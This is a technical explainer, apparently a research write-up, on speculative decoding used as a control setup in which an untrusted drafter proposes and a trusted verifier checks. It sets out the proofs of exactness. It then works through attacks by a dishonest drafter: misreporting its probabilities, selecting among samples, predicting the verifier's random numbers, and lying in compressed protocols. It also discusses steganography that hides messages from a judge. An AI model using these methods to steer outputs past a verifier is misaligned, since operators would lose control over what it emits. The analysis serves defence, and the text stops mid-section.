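# Placing untrusted model components behind a trusted verifier without changing the output distribution

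## Drafting, verifying and what it means to leave the output distribution unchanged

Speculative decoding makes large language models generate text faster. A drafter, which takes little compute to run, proposes the next few words. The model whose text the user wants (the target model, or verifier) checks all the proposals in a single pass, keeps those that pass the check and replaces the first that fails. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2023) and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method independently. Both proved that, under the right checking rule, every possible text has the same probability as if the target model had generated it alone. Google now uses the technique for the AI Overviews in its search engine, according to *Looking back at speculative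 decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2024), and newer techniques built on it account for the speed of the Gemini 3.5 Flash model, according to *A New Era of Discovery* (Matias, 2026).

The proof holds for any drafter. This suggests a use besides speed, in which an untrusted component drafts and a trusted model verifies. Whether the guarantee is useful there depends on exactly what stays unchanged, which we need some definitions to state.

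### From a prefix to the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common tokenizer splits "One small step for man, one giant leap for mankind" into 12 tokens, so a model has to run 12 times to write it.

Each run of the model starts from the text so far, called the prefix. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". Sampling means drawing one token at random with those probabilities. The system appends that token to the prefix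 and runs the model again.

Operators can sharpen or flatten the distribution with a setting called temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. In the same example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always chooses that token. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so the same model and prefix give the same text every time.

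Leviathan and colleagues treat all such settings as sampling from an adjusted distribution. Here p is the target's next-token distribution after adjustment, and q is the drafter's. (Some papers, including the one by Chen and colleagues, swap the letters.) "Unchanged" therefore always means unchanged relative to a particular model at particular settings, since the same target has a different p at temperature 0.5 than at temperature 1.

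### Why checking costs less than writing

To generate one token, the hardware must read all of the model's weights from memory, which can be around a terabyte for a large model. The chips can usually perform hundreds of arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but a language model writing a single text needs only a few operations per byte, so most of the arithmetic capacity is unused.

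The target model cannot use that capacity by generating several tokens at once, because each token depends on the ones before it. But once the next five tokens have been guessed, the input at every position is known, so the target can compute its distribution after the first guess, after the first two, and so on, in one pass that reads the weights once.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the target model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, took 14.1 milliseconds per token, and the 4-billion-parameter drafter took 1.8. If the target accepts four drafted tokens in one pass, that pass also yields a fifth token, because it has already computed the distribution after the last drafted one. The five tokens then take about 21 milliseconds instead of 70. In practice the target rejects some drafted tokens, and the measured speedup was between 1.9 and 2.5 times.

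The speedup depends on a pass over several positions taking about as long as a pass over one, which varies with the hardware and software. Chordiya (2026), in *Lossless but Not Free*, timed these passes on a laptop. With one software library, a pass over five tokens took 42.3 milliseconds, against 35.2 for one. With another, the time rose from 51.0 milliseconds for two tokens to 164.9 for five, and speculative decoding ran at about half the speed of ordinary decoding. The guarantee that the output distribution is unchanged is mathematical, and it held in the slow configurations too.

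The drafter also does not have to be a separate small model. *An Empirical Study of Speculative Decoding on Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) distinguishes drafters that reuse the target's own early layers, drafters that are extra modules attached to the target, and methods that use no neural model at all. Leviathan and colleagues tried using a table of which word tends to follow which. In English-to-German translation, the target accepted about a fifth of the table's guesses, which was enough for a speedup of 1.25 times. A bad drafter wastes time but does not make the text worse, provided the checking rule is exact.

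### Same distribution, same text, equally good text

The output distribution is unchanged if, for every prefix s and every token x, the whole system emits x after s with probability p(x | s), the probability the target assigns. Every complete text is then as likely as it would be under the target alone, because the probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. A checking rule with this property is called exact, or lossless. A rule that gives up this property to accept more proposals is called relaxed, or lossy.

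A system that matches the target distribution exactly at every token also matches it over whole texts, but small per-token errors accumulate. Suppose that at each token a system has a one in a thousand chance of emitting something the target would never write. Over a thousand tokens, the chance of at least one such error is 63 percent.

An unchanged output distribution does not guarantee the same text, just as two fair coins can land differently. Chen and colleagues did not expect identical outputs from decoding with and without a drafter, because the two procedures use random numbers differently and small rounding differences can make the texts diverge. Greedy decoding is the exception because it puts all the probability on one text, so the same distribution means the same text.

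Chordiya tested both properties. With greedy decoding on five prompts, the texts with and without a drafter were identical token for token. With sampling, a standard statistical test compared token frequencies in about 9,200 tokens from each procedure and found no detectable difference (p-value 0.976). This is decent evidence that the code implements the rule correctly, but weak evidence about rare events. A fault that inserted one bad token in every hundred thousand would probably not have appeared in the sample at all, so ruling out such faults depends on the proof.

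The claim that the text is equally good is weaker still, and is easily mistaken for the claim that the distribution is unchanged. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Chen and colleagues report 45.1 percent solved without the drafter and 47.0 percent with it. On a summarization test, the scores were 0.112 and 0.114 respectively. Similar scores are consistent with an unchanged distribution, but also with many changed ones. A system that replaced some of its correct programs with programs that pass the same tests but contain a hidden flaw would score the same. Matias describes Google's current methods as having "no loss in quality", but that wording alone could mean either claim.

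The gap matters because people usually justify relaxed rules with quality scores. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) finds that relaxation "silently rewrites the decoding distribution" and can degrade the text, sometimes severely.

### Two ways to measure a change

Once a rule is inexact, the size of the change needs a number. Two different numbers are useful, and they can disagree badly.

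Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It equals half the sum, over all tokens, of the absolute difference between each token's two probabilities. It also equals one minus the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each token. Leviathan and colleagues prove that the two calculations are equal.

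The ratio cap is a number C such that no output is more than C times as likely under the full system as under the target alone. A cap of 1 forces the two distributions to be identical, since both must sum to one. If the system can emit an output that has probability zero under the target, no finite cap exists.

Here are two cases with a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C.

| | A | B | C | Total variation distance | Smallest ratio cap |
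|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case: target | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | | |
| First case: system's output | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Second case: target | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | | |
| Second case: system's output | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 10 |

In the first case the absolute differences are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and half their sum is 0.3. The overlap is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7, which also gives 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The event "the token is A" shows this difference, with probability 0.5 under the target and 0.2 in the output. This is a large change in the distribution, but no token has become more than twice as likely.

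In the second case the distance is under one percent, and most quality tests would miss the change, but C has become ten times as likely. If C is the token that starts a destructive command, the second system is more worrying. Total variation distance is useful to someone who cares how often the system departs from the target at all, but the cap is better for someone who fears a rare and very bad output.

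The cap also works without anyone specifying in advance which outputs are bad, because if no single output is more than C times as likely, no set of outputs is either. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a guarantee of this form for a system that combines several models and may decline to answer. For every set of unsafe outputs, the system's chance of producing one is at most R times the average chance among the safest models in the group, where R is a number the operator picks. The guarantee is useful only if those models are very unlikely to produce anything unsafe. If R is ten and their average risk is five percent, the guarantee allows a fifty percent risk, which is too high.

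Per-token caps compound over a text, just as departures do. If each token can become at most 1.01 times as likely, a particular text of 1,000 tokens can become up to 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, times as likely. A cap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to each token or to the whole output.

### Trust, and two senses of "verifier"

Here, a trusted model is one that its operators assume is not working against them. They make no such assumption about an untrusted model, though it may be well behaved. Kalai and colleagues call untrusted models "arbitrary" and allow them to be safe, unreliable or adversarial. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) defines unsafe models by the worst case, in which an adversary fully controls them and they may follow any probability distribution. This kind of trust concerns intent, not skill, so a trusted model can still be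 ignorant or wrong.

A control architecture is an arrangement of models and checks meant to stay safe even if one of the models is working against the operators. In such arrangements, one model often proposes and another verifies. This sounds like speculative decoding partly because "verifier" has two meanings.

In speculative decoding, the verifier supplies a reference distribution and does not assess whether a proposed token is good. The acceptance rule compares the token's probability under the target model with its probability under the drafter, so it may reject an excellent token if the drafter gives it a higher probability than the target does. Terrible tokens still appear in the output as often as they would if the target generated the text alone.

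The other kind of verifier is a judge, which accepts or rejects a proposal, such as a line of code or a whole answer. A judge has no distribution of its own to preserve. Suppose a proposer gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the judge rejects only C, and the system redraws until a proposal passes. The system then outputs A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time. The proposer still determines the relative probabilities of the outputs the judge accepts.

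That freedom matters because some faults are invisible to any judge. Kalai and colleagues point to steganography, the hiding of secret messages in innocent-looking text or images, which can be provably undetectable by inspecting the output. In their example, a picture of a horse in a meadow encodes a credit card number. The picture looks normal, but the model that hid the number assigns it a far higher probability than ordinary models do. Comparing these probabilities can therefore expose the fault, provided that they are available and that the reference model would rarely have produced the same output by chance.

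The two settings also differ in which model is stronger. In ordinary speculative decoding, the drafter is small and the verifier is large. Chen and colleagues used a drafter with 4 billion parameters and a verifier with 70 billion, while Leviathan and colleagues usually got the best results from drafters about a hundred times smaller than the target. The guarantee keeps the weaker model's guesses from changing the distribution of the stronger model's text. In control, the untrusted proposer is usually the stronger model, which is why an operator would want to use it. An exact rule would still return the verifier's distribution, which is now the weaker model's. This leaves open how much of the stronger model's ability can get past such a check, and how far an operator would have to loosen the rule to let more of it through.

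## The accept-or-resample rule and its proof

Checking several guesses in one pass predates speculative decoding. *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models* (Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit, 2018) used auxiliary models to guess the next few tokens, ran the target model on all the guesses together and kept the longest prefix that greedy decoding would also have produced. This test works because greedy decoding allows only one token at each step, whereas sampling can allow several. If the target gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, either can be the next word, and a system that accepted both whenever they were guessed would output them in the drafter's proportions instead of the target's.

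The accept-or-resample rule from Leviathan's and Chen's teams solves this problem. Leviathan and colleagues present it as an extension of speculative execution, in which a processor starts a task before determining whether the program will need the result. In their version, the result is needed only with some probability.

### One round, step by step

A round starts from the text so far. Call the number of tokens to draft g.

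1. The drafter generates g tokens one after another. For each one, the system keeps the whole distribution q that the token came from.
2. The target runs once over all the drafts. This gives g + 1 distributions, one for each drafted position and one for the position after the last draft.
3. The system goes through the drafts from left to right. For each draft x it picks a random number between 0 and 1, and accepts x if the number is no larger than p(x)/q(x).
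4. At the first rejection, the system discards that draft and all later ones. It draws one replacement from the residual distribution, which is the positive part of p minus q at that position, rescaled to sum to one.
5. If all g drafts pass, the system draws one more token, the bonus token, from the target's distribution after the last draft.

Under step 3, the system always accepts a token if the target gives it at least as much probability as the drafter does. It accepts any other token with probability p(x)/q(x). After a rejection, the system must discard the later drafted tokens because both models computed their probabilities as if the rejected token were part of the text.

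Every round adds at least one token and at most g + 1, so even a useless drafter cannot increase the number of target passes. In an example from Leviathan and colleagues, a 97-million-parameter target with a 6-million-parameter drafter needed nine target passes to generate a 38-token sentence.

### The proof for one token

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with target probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and drafter probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

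| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, p | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Drafter, q | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Chance of accepting the token once drafted | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Drafted and accepted, min(p, q) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Supplied by replacements, p − min(p, q) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Output | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |

The drafter proposes B twice as often as the target would, so the system rejects half of those proposals, or 0.3 of all drafts. Only A has less probability under the drafter than under the target, so the residual distribution puts all its probability on A, and every rejected B becomes an A. This raises A's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, its probability under the target.

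The general proof follows the same two paths. A token y can come out because the drafter proposed it and the system accepted it, which has probability

q(y) × min(1, p(y)/q(y)) = min(p(y), q(y)).

Summing this over all tokens gives the overall chance of acceptance, which equals the overlap. The chance of rejection is one minus the overlap.

The rule can also output y as a replacement after a rejection. Before rescaling, the residual gives y a weight of p(y) − min(p(y), q(y)), which is zero wherever the drafter's probability is higher. These weights sum to one minus the overlap, which is also the probability of a rejection. Rescaling divides by this number and the probability of a rejection multiplies by it, so the two cancel. Replacements therefore contribute p(y) − min(p(y), q(y)) to the probability of outputting y, and adding the accepted part, min(p(y), q(y)), gives p(y).

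If p and q are identical, the residual is zero everywhere and rescaling it would mean dividing by zero. But the system never uses the residual in this case, because it never rejects a sample.

The proof doesn't require q to resemble p. If a drafter proposes C every time, the system accepts a fifth of its proposals. In the other four fifths it draws from the residual, which is now 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B, so the output probabilities are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The proof does assume that the draft was sampled from the same q used in the ratio and that the random numbers are fresh, which matters a great deal if the drafter is dishonest.

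*AutoAssumption* (Sadalski, Guo and colleagues, 2026) writes out the whole argument, from one token to the full loop, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It does the same for 26 speculative decoding algorithms, including a few baselines. It proves that eight published decoders are exact, five of which had previously been described as exact without a proof.

### Why the replacement cannot come from p

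It is tempting to simplify step 4. If the target does not like the draft, why not just ask the target for a token?

In the example, this would add 0.3 × (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to the accepted part, (0.2, 0.3, 0.2), giving output probabilities of (0.35, 0.39, 0.26). Token A, which the drafter proposes too rarely, falls from 0.5 to 0.35, while B and C each become 1.3 times as likely as under the target. The total variation distance from the target is 0.15. In general, if the drafter proposes a token at least as often as the target would, this version multiplies the token's target probability by one plus the rejection rate, which biases the output toward the drafter.

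The cause is double counting. Acceptance already gives B its full probability of 0.3, and a fresh draw from p adds more. *REAL Loss* (2026), a paper on training drafters, calls the distribution of accepted tokens "subtle but important" and uses it to train for longer accepted runs. Accepted tokens do not have distribution p on their own, but only when combined with the replacements. In the example, the accepted tokens are A, B and C in the proportions 2 to 3 to 2, which matches neither the target's distribution nor the drafter's.

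Leviathan and colleagues compare their rule with an exact rule that redraws from p after a rejection. This other rule is a one-attempt version of rejection sampling, a standard statistical method. Let M be the largest value of p(x)/q(x) over all tokens. The rule accepts a draft x with probability p(x)/(M q(x)), and otherwise draws from p. In the example M is 2.5, so the rule always accepts A, accepts B a fifth of the time and accepts C two fifths of the time. The probabilities of drafting and accepting A, B and C are then 0.2, 0.12 and 0.08, which is 40 percent of each token's target probability. Since the accepted tokens already have the target's proportions, drawing from p after a rejection keeps the output distribution equal to p.

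This rule accepts 40 percent of drafts instead of 70. When the drafter gives a token far less probability than the target does, M is very large and the rule rejects almost every draft. If the drafter gives zero probability to any token the target might produce, M is infinite and the rule never accepts a draft.

### From one token to a whole text

The one-token proof covers a single position after a fixed prefix. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to whole texts by induction on length. By the one-token proof, the first token has the target's distribution given the prompt. Suppose that every text of t tokens has the same probability as under the target. The one-token proof also shows that the next token after any such text has the target's distribution for that prefix. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the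 target's probability for every text of t + 1 tokens, so the result holds for any length.

The output distribution is unchanged even though the target computes its later distributions on a prefix that the drafter wrote. The verifier accepts or replaces each drafted token before it enters the text permanently, and the prefix ending in the resulting token occurs exactly as often as it would under the target alone.

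To extend the example to a second token, suppose the target gives X a probability of 0.6 after A. With probability 0.2, the first token is an accepted A, and the system checks the second draft token next. With probability 0.3, the first token is a replacement A, and the next token comes from a new round. X follows with probability 0.6 in both cases, so the text "A X" has probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.30, which equals the target's 0.5 × 0.6.

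The one-token proof applies without change to each later draft, even though the drafter writes all g tokens before the target checks any of them. Sadalski and colleagues devote a separate lemma to this. Once the earlier tokens are fixed, the next draft depends only on them, not on the random numbers that decided whether to accept them. Knowing that the earlier drafts passed therefore doesn't change the next draft's distribution, which is still q for that prefix, and its acceptance uses a fresh random number. The bonus token needs no such argument because it is drawn directly from the target.

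So no error builds up over a long text, at least in exact arithmetic.

### Greedy decoding and other settings

Under greedy decoding, p puts probability 1 on the target's top choice and 0 on every other token. If the drafted token x is the top choice, p(x)/q(x) is at least 1 and the system accepts it. If x is any other token, the ratio is 0 and the system rejects it. The residual is then positive only at the target's top choice, so the system replaces x with that token. The general rule therefore reduces to blockwise decoding's rule, which keeps drafted tokens as long as they match the target's top choices and corrects the first one that does not. This works even if the drafter samples at random, although a greedy drafter usually matches more often.

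Greedy decoding also tends to be faster. Leviathan and colleagues tested an 11-billion-parameter translation model with a 77-million-parameter drafter. Greedy decoding had an acceptance rate of 0.75 and a speedup of 3.4 times, compared with 0.62 and 2.6 times for sampling at temperature 1.

The proof also covers other sampling settings, because p is defined as the distribution after adjustment. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set threshold. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

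With top-k sampling and k = 2, the target in the example becomes 0.625, 0.375 and 0. The system then rejects C whenever the drafter proposes it, so C can't appear in the text, whichever drafter is used. The drafter may use different sampling settings from the target, as long as q is the drafter's distribution after its own settings are applied. Leviathan and colleagues used the same settings for both models in their experiments, but suggest that different ones might be faster.

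Modern systems also adjust the target's probabilities in many other ways, such as penalizing repeated words, forcing the output to fit a grammar or embedding a watermark. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines*, point out that the guarantee then requires the system to compute each adjustment from the right prefix. Suppose an operator forbids the end-of-text token until the model has written 20 tokens. When the system checks the third draft, it must count the text so far and the first two drafts, but not the fourth. If every adjustment and the stopping rule use the prefix that ordinary decoding would have used at that position, then the induction holds, and the whole output has the same distribution as ordinary decoding with those adjustments.

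### How many tokens a round produces

Speed depends on how often the system accepts drafts. Suppose each draft that the system reaches passes with the same probability a, independently of the others. A round always produces one token. It produces a second if the first draft passes, which has probability a, a third if the first two pass, which has probability a², and so on. The expected number is

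1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a).

With a = 0.7 and g = 4, this is 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 + 0.240, or about 2.77 tokens per target pass. As g increases, this approaches a limit of 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.33.

The acceptance rate a is the overlap between the two models, averaged over prefixes. Leviathan and colleagues found values between 0.5 and 0.9 for drafters around a hundred times smaller than the target. For LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter dialogue model, sampling with a 100-million-parameter drafter gave 0.57, and using an 8-billion-parameter drafter, which is 80 times larger, raised the rate only to 0.74.

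Longer drafts also take more time to generate. If one drafter step takes a fraction c of the time of a target pass, and checking several tokens takes no longer than generating one, the speedup is the number of tokens per round divided by 1 + gc. With a = 0.7 and c = 0.05, it peaks at about 2.35 times for five or six drafted tokens and falls to about 2.06 times for twelve. When Leviathan and colleagues compared this formula with real timings, it predicted a speedup of 3.2 times for greedy translation with their smallest drafter, and they measured 3.4. With an 800-million-parameter drafter, it predicted 2.5 and they measured 1.7. They attribute the larger gaps to differences in how well the two implementations were optimized and to the assumption that acceptances are independent.

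The independence assumption may cause less error than it seems to. On a laptop, with a 0.5-billion-parameter drafter, a 3-billion-parameter target and four drafts per round, Chordiya found that the system accepted 66.4 percent of first drafts, 48.0 percent of second drafts, 34.8 percent of third drafts and 24.2 percent of fourth drafts. These percentages count a draft as a failure whenever an earlier one failed. Among the drafts the system reached, the rate stayed between 66 and 73 percent at all four positions. With a constant a of 0.7, the formula gives 2.77 tokens per round, close to the measured figure of about 2.7, although Chordiya concludes that no constant rate can reproduce that figure. The formula gives only about 1.7 if a is the share of all drafts that the system accepted (43 percent), because that share includes drafts it threw away without checking.

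Yin and colleagues derive a formula that does not assume independence, so it applies even when the overlap varies a lot from one prefix to the next. The expected number of rejections in a text is the total variation distance between target and drafter, averaged over texts sampled from the target and summed over positions. In a simulation with 50 tokens, the formula gave 16.41 rejections, and the average over simulated runs converged to that number. If drafting takes no time and drafts can run to the end of the text, each rejection requires about one target pass, so the simulated setup would produce roughly three tokens per pass.

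None of this affects the output. In the Lean proof, only the theorem about the number of tokens relies on the independence assumption.

### Why no exact rule accepts more often

With a single draft token, no exact rule can accept the draft with probability greater than the overlap. The system keeps a drafted token y only if the drafter proposes y, which has probability q(y), and the output is y, which has probability p(y) under any exact rule. The probability that both happen is at most the smaller of the two. Summing these bounds over all tokens gives the overlap, which is 70 percent in the example.

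The accept-or-resample rule reaches this limit, which makes it a maximal coupling, a way of drawing two samples jointly so that each keeps its own distribution and the two match as often as possible. *Accelerated Diffusion Models via Speculative Sampling* (2025) notes that the procedure was already well known in probability theory. *UniVer* (2026) states the same limit in terms of optimal transport, the study of the best way to turn one distribution into another, where the best way here is the one with the fewest rejections.

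Other exact rules can accept far fewer drafts than the limit allows. The simplest is the sample-and-match rule. The target draws its own token, and the system accepts the draft if the two are equal. This rule is exact because the output is always the target's own draw. In the example, the two tokens match 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 32 percent of the time. As *Trees from Marginals* (2026) points out, this rule can reject drafts even when the same model drafts and checks. If the drafter in the example had the target's distribution, the draft would match 38 percent of the time, whereas the accept-or-resample rule would accept every draft.

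Yin and colleagues extend the limit to whole texts. They consider all rules that check drafted tokens in order, with any acceptance probabilities and any way of drawing replacements. They prove that no exact rule of this kind has fewer expected rejections than the one that accepts each token with probability min(1, p/q). Accepting a token with a higher probability would make it too common, and replacements can only add to its probability. An operator who wants more speed from this kind of rule therefore has to find a better drafter or give up exactness. The limit does not cover methods that choose among several drafts or judge a block of tokens jointly, and some of those accept more tokens.

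## What the proof requires of an untrusted drafter

The accept-or-resample rule is exact for "any valid proposal distribution q" (Cho, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *LOOPSPEC*). But the verifier receives a token and the probabilities supplied as q, and the proof assumes that the drafter really sampled the token from that q (Shlomi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026, *On the SPOT*). The proof in *DEER* (2025) also requires the random number in the acceptance test to be independent of the draft.

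Ordinary software meets both conditions if it has no bugs. An untrusted drafter may break either one on purpose.

### Proposing one thing and reporting another

Take the same target as before, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C. A drafter proposes C every time, but reports that it sampled from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The verifier computes p(C)/q(C) = 0.2/0.2 = 1 and accepts. C now comes out every time instead of a fifth of the time. (This attack and the others below are original calculations from the rules, not published results.)

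The verifier accepts any token whose reported probability is no higher than its target probability, so a drafter that knows nothing about p can get its chosen token accepted by reporting a tiny number. A drafter that predicts p well can report p itself and look like an excellent drafter. Either can get any token accepted unless its target probability is zero, because the ratio is then zero whatever the drafter reports. Greedy decoding leaves only one possible token, so the attack fails. Top-k sampling with k = 2 rules out C, but the drafter can choose freely between A and B. Under plain sampling, the softmax gives every token some probability, so the drafter can write almost any text it likes, except for the bonus token, which the verifier draws itself.

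The rule is vulnerable because it guarantees the target's distribution only on average over the drafter's draws. With an honest q of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the verifier accepts every draft of A or C and replaces half of the B drafts with A. No single draft yields the target's distribution, so the output follows it only if the drafter draws A, B and C in the proportions given by q. The drafter's random draw is therefore part of the sampling, and whoever controls it can change the output distribution.

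The mixture can also be wrong by accident, as it was in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. If the drafter always proposes its top choice, B, but reports B's softmax probability of 0.6, the system outputs A half the time, B half the time, and never C. *DMTP* (2026) describes an engine that avoids a related mistake. Its drafter samples only from its top few candidates, so the engine saves their rescaled probabilities instead of the original ones.

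Selecting among samples drawn from q also breaks the condition. If q gives C a probability of 20 percent, and a drafter samples twice and submits C whenever either sample is C, it proposes C 36 percent of the time, and the verifier accepts it every time. *Tsubame* (Weng, Hu and Yairi, 2026) points out the same problem in systems that keep or prune sampled tokens according to their scores.

An operator could look for misreporting by comparing a drafter's proposals with its reported probabilities over many rounds. If a drafter reported a probability of 0.2 for C ten times and proposed it all ten times, the odds of this happening by chance would be about one in ten million. But this comparison wouldn't catch a drafter that misreports only once, at the token that decides whether a command deletes a file, because a single proposal of a token with a probability of 0.2 is common.

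Whether the proof applies depends on which part of the drafter is untrusted. When the operator runs the drafter's network on its own machines, the operator's code usually turns the logits into q, draws the token and passes the same q to the acceptance test. Malicious weights can then change only q, and the proof holds for every q. The attack requires control of either the step that draws the token or the message that reports its probability. An outsider has that control if the drafter runs on a computer the operator doesn't manage.

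### Letting the verifier draw the token

The most direct repair is to have the verifier, not the drafter, draw the proposal. The drafter sends its whole distribution q. The verifier generates its random numbers only after receiving q, then draws a proposal from q and runs the usual test. The one-token proof applies to any q the drafter sends, so the output has distribution p even if the drafter chooses q maliciously, and the acceptance rate is still the overlap between p and q.

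The drafter must commit to its distribution before the verifier publishes the random number for the draw. Otherwise, the drafter can arrange the distribution so that the number selects C while C's reported probability stays small, which makes the original attack possible again.

The main overhead is communication, studied in systems that draft on a phone or other small device and verify in a data center. *AsymSpec* (2026) notes that the acceptance test needs only the proposed token and its probability under q, while sampling an exact replacement after a rejection may need the rest of q. *A Pipelined Collaborative Speculative Decoding Framework for Efficient Edge-Cloud LLM Inference* (2026) reports under 50 bytes per round for the former and tens of kilobytes for the latter.

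*Quantize-Sample-and-Verify* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compresses each distribution by rounding every probability to a multiple of 1/n, for some whole number n. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of bits needed is the base-2 logarithm of the binomial coefficient "n + V − 1 choose V − 1", rounded up. For 50,000 tokens and n = 100, this is about 1,040 bits, or 130 bytes. At 40 kilobits per second, the slower of the two connection speeds in the paper's simulations, sending one compressed distribution takes about 26 milliseconds, whereas sending 50,000 separate 16-bit probabilities would take 20 seconds.

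Rounding the drafter's distribution doesn't harm exactness as long as the proposal is sampled from the rounded distribution. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier systems for sampling first and rounding afterwards. In the running example, rounding (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) to quarters gives (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). If the drafter samples from the first distribution and the verifier tests against the second, the output probabilities are 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16 instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In Zhang and colleagues' own scheme, the device samples the proposal, so the operator has to trust the device to sample correctly. Having the verifier sample instead would remove that assumption without changing the size of the compressed message.

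Delay is harder to avoid. An ordinary drafter needs the token the verifier drew before it can compute the next distribution, so drafting four tokens takes four exchanges of messages. The block drafters used in *ReAnchor* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026) predict distributions for several future positions in one pass, without needing the tokens in between. Such a drafter could send all of its distributions in one message and leave every draw to the verifier. A fixed table of which word follows which, like the one Leviathan and colleagues tried, has to be sent only once, before generation starts.

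Shortcuts that send less than the full q require the verifier to trust the drafter again. Suppose a drafter samples honestly from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and always reports the right probability for the token it proposes. But whenever it proposes B, it claims that the rest of its distribution was 0.4 for A and 0 for C. The verifier rejects half of the B proposals and replaces two thirds of those rejected with C, which raises C's probability from 0.2 to 0.4. In the pipelined framework above, the data center sends its most likely tokens back after a rejection and the device draws the replacement itself, which gives the device even more control.

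*Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2025) gives a protocol that needs less communication and still reaches almost the full overlap. After a rejection, the verifier draws candidates from p one at a time, each with a random height below the token's target probability. The drafter replies "yes" if that height is above its own probability for the token and "no" otherwise, and the search ends at the first "yes". The exchange takes two messages on average, and their length grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. However, the protocol assumes that both parties cooperate, and a dishonest drafter could reply "no" until the verifier drew C.

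An operator who has a copy of the drafter's weights can check the reports instead. In *DiFR* (2025), a method for auditing companies that run models for others, the auditor runs both the drafter and the target once over the finished text to recover p and q at every position, which exposes a false q. To check that a token was sampled from q, the auditor also needs the drafter's random seed, because the seed and the drafter's logits together determine each token.

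### Treating every draft as certain

The point-mass rule does not use the drafter's reported probabilities. It sets q(x) = 1 for a proposed token x, as if the drafter had been certain of it. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is then p(x), and the system accepts x with that probability, as *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) notes for drafters that always propose their top choice. After a rejection, the residual distribution is the target's distribution with x removed and the rest rescaled.

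The system outputs x with probability p(x). It outputs any other token y with probability

(1 − p(x)) × p(y)/(1 − p(x)) = p(y).

This holds for each x separately, so it doesn't matter how the drafter picked x or what it was trying to achieve.

The output distribution can change if the drafter can predict u, the random number in the acceptance test. Suppose the drafter proposes C when u is at most 0.2, which the verifier accepts, and proposes A otherwise. If u is above 0.5, the verifier rejects A and chooses between B and C in the proportions 3 to 2. The probability of C is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, twice what it should be. Proposing B instead of A when u is between 0.3 and 0.5 raises it further, to about 0.457.

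The simpler strategy doubles the probability of any token except the target's top choice. A passage of 20 such tokens becomes 2^20, or about a million, times as likely.

The verifier can prevent this by generating u after the draft arrives, from a source that the drafter can't predict, such as a cryptographic generator with a secret key. Operators like fixed seeds because they make runs repeatable, but anyone who has the seed and knows how the software uses it can compute u in advance. u must also be unpredictable when the verifier draws from q, because a drafter that can predict u can send a distribution that puts all its probability on one token and carry out the attack above.

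The point-mass rule usually accepts fewer drafts than the accept-or-resample rule. In the running example, a drafter that samples from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) gets 32 percent of its proposals accepted under the point-mass rule, the same as under the sample-and-match rule, and 70 percent under the accept-or-resample rule. But the point-mass rule can accept more, because it lets a drafter always propose its best guess. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the target gives one a probability of 0.9 while the drafter gives it 0.6. The accept-or-resample rule accepts 70 percent of proposals sampled from q, while the point-mass rule accepts 90 percent if the drafter always proposes the likelier token.

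If the output must have distribution p for every fixed proposal x, and the draft carries no information about the verifier's random numbers, then the output equals x with probability exactly p(x), and no verification rule can raise that rate. The accept-or-resample rule exceeds it only because it relies on the drafter's draw for some of its randomness. An operator who wants the higher acceptance rate without trusting that draw has to allow some safe dependence between the draft and the verifier's random numbers.

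### Emitting only the target's own draws

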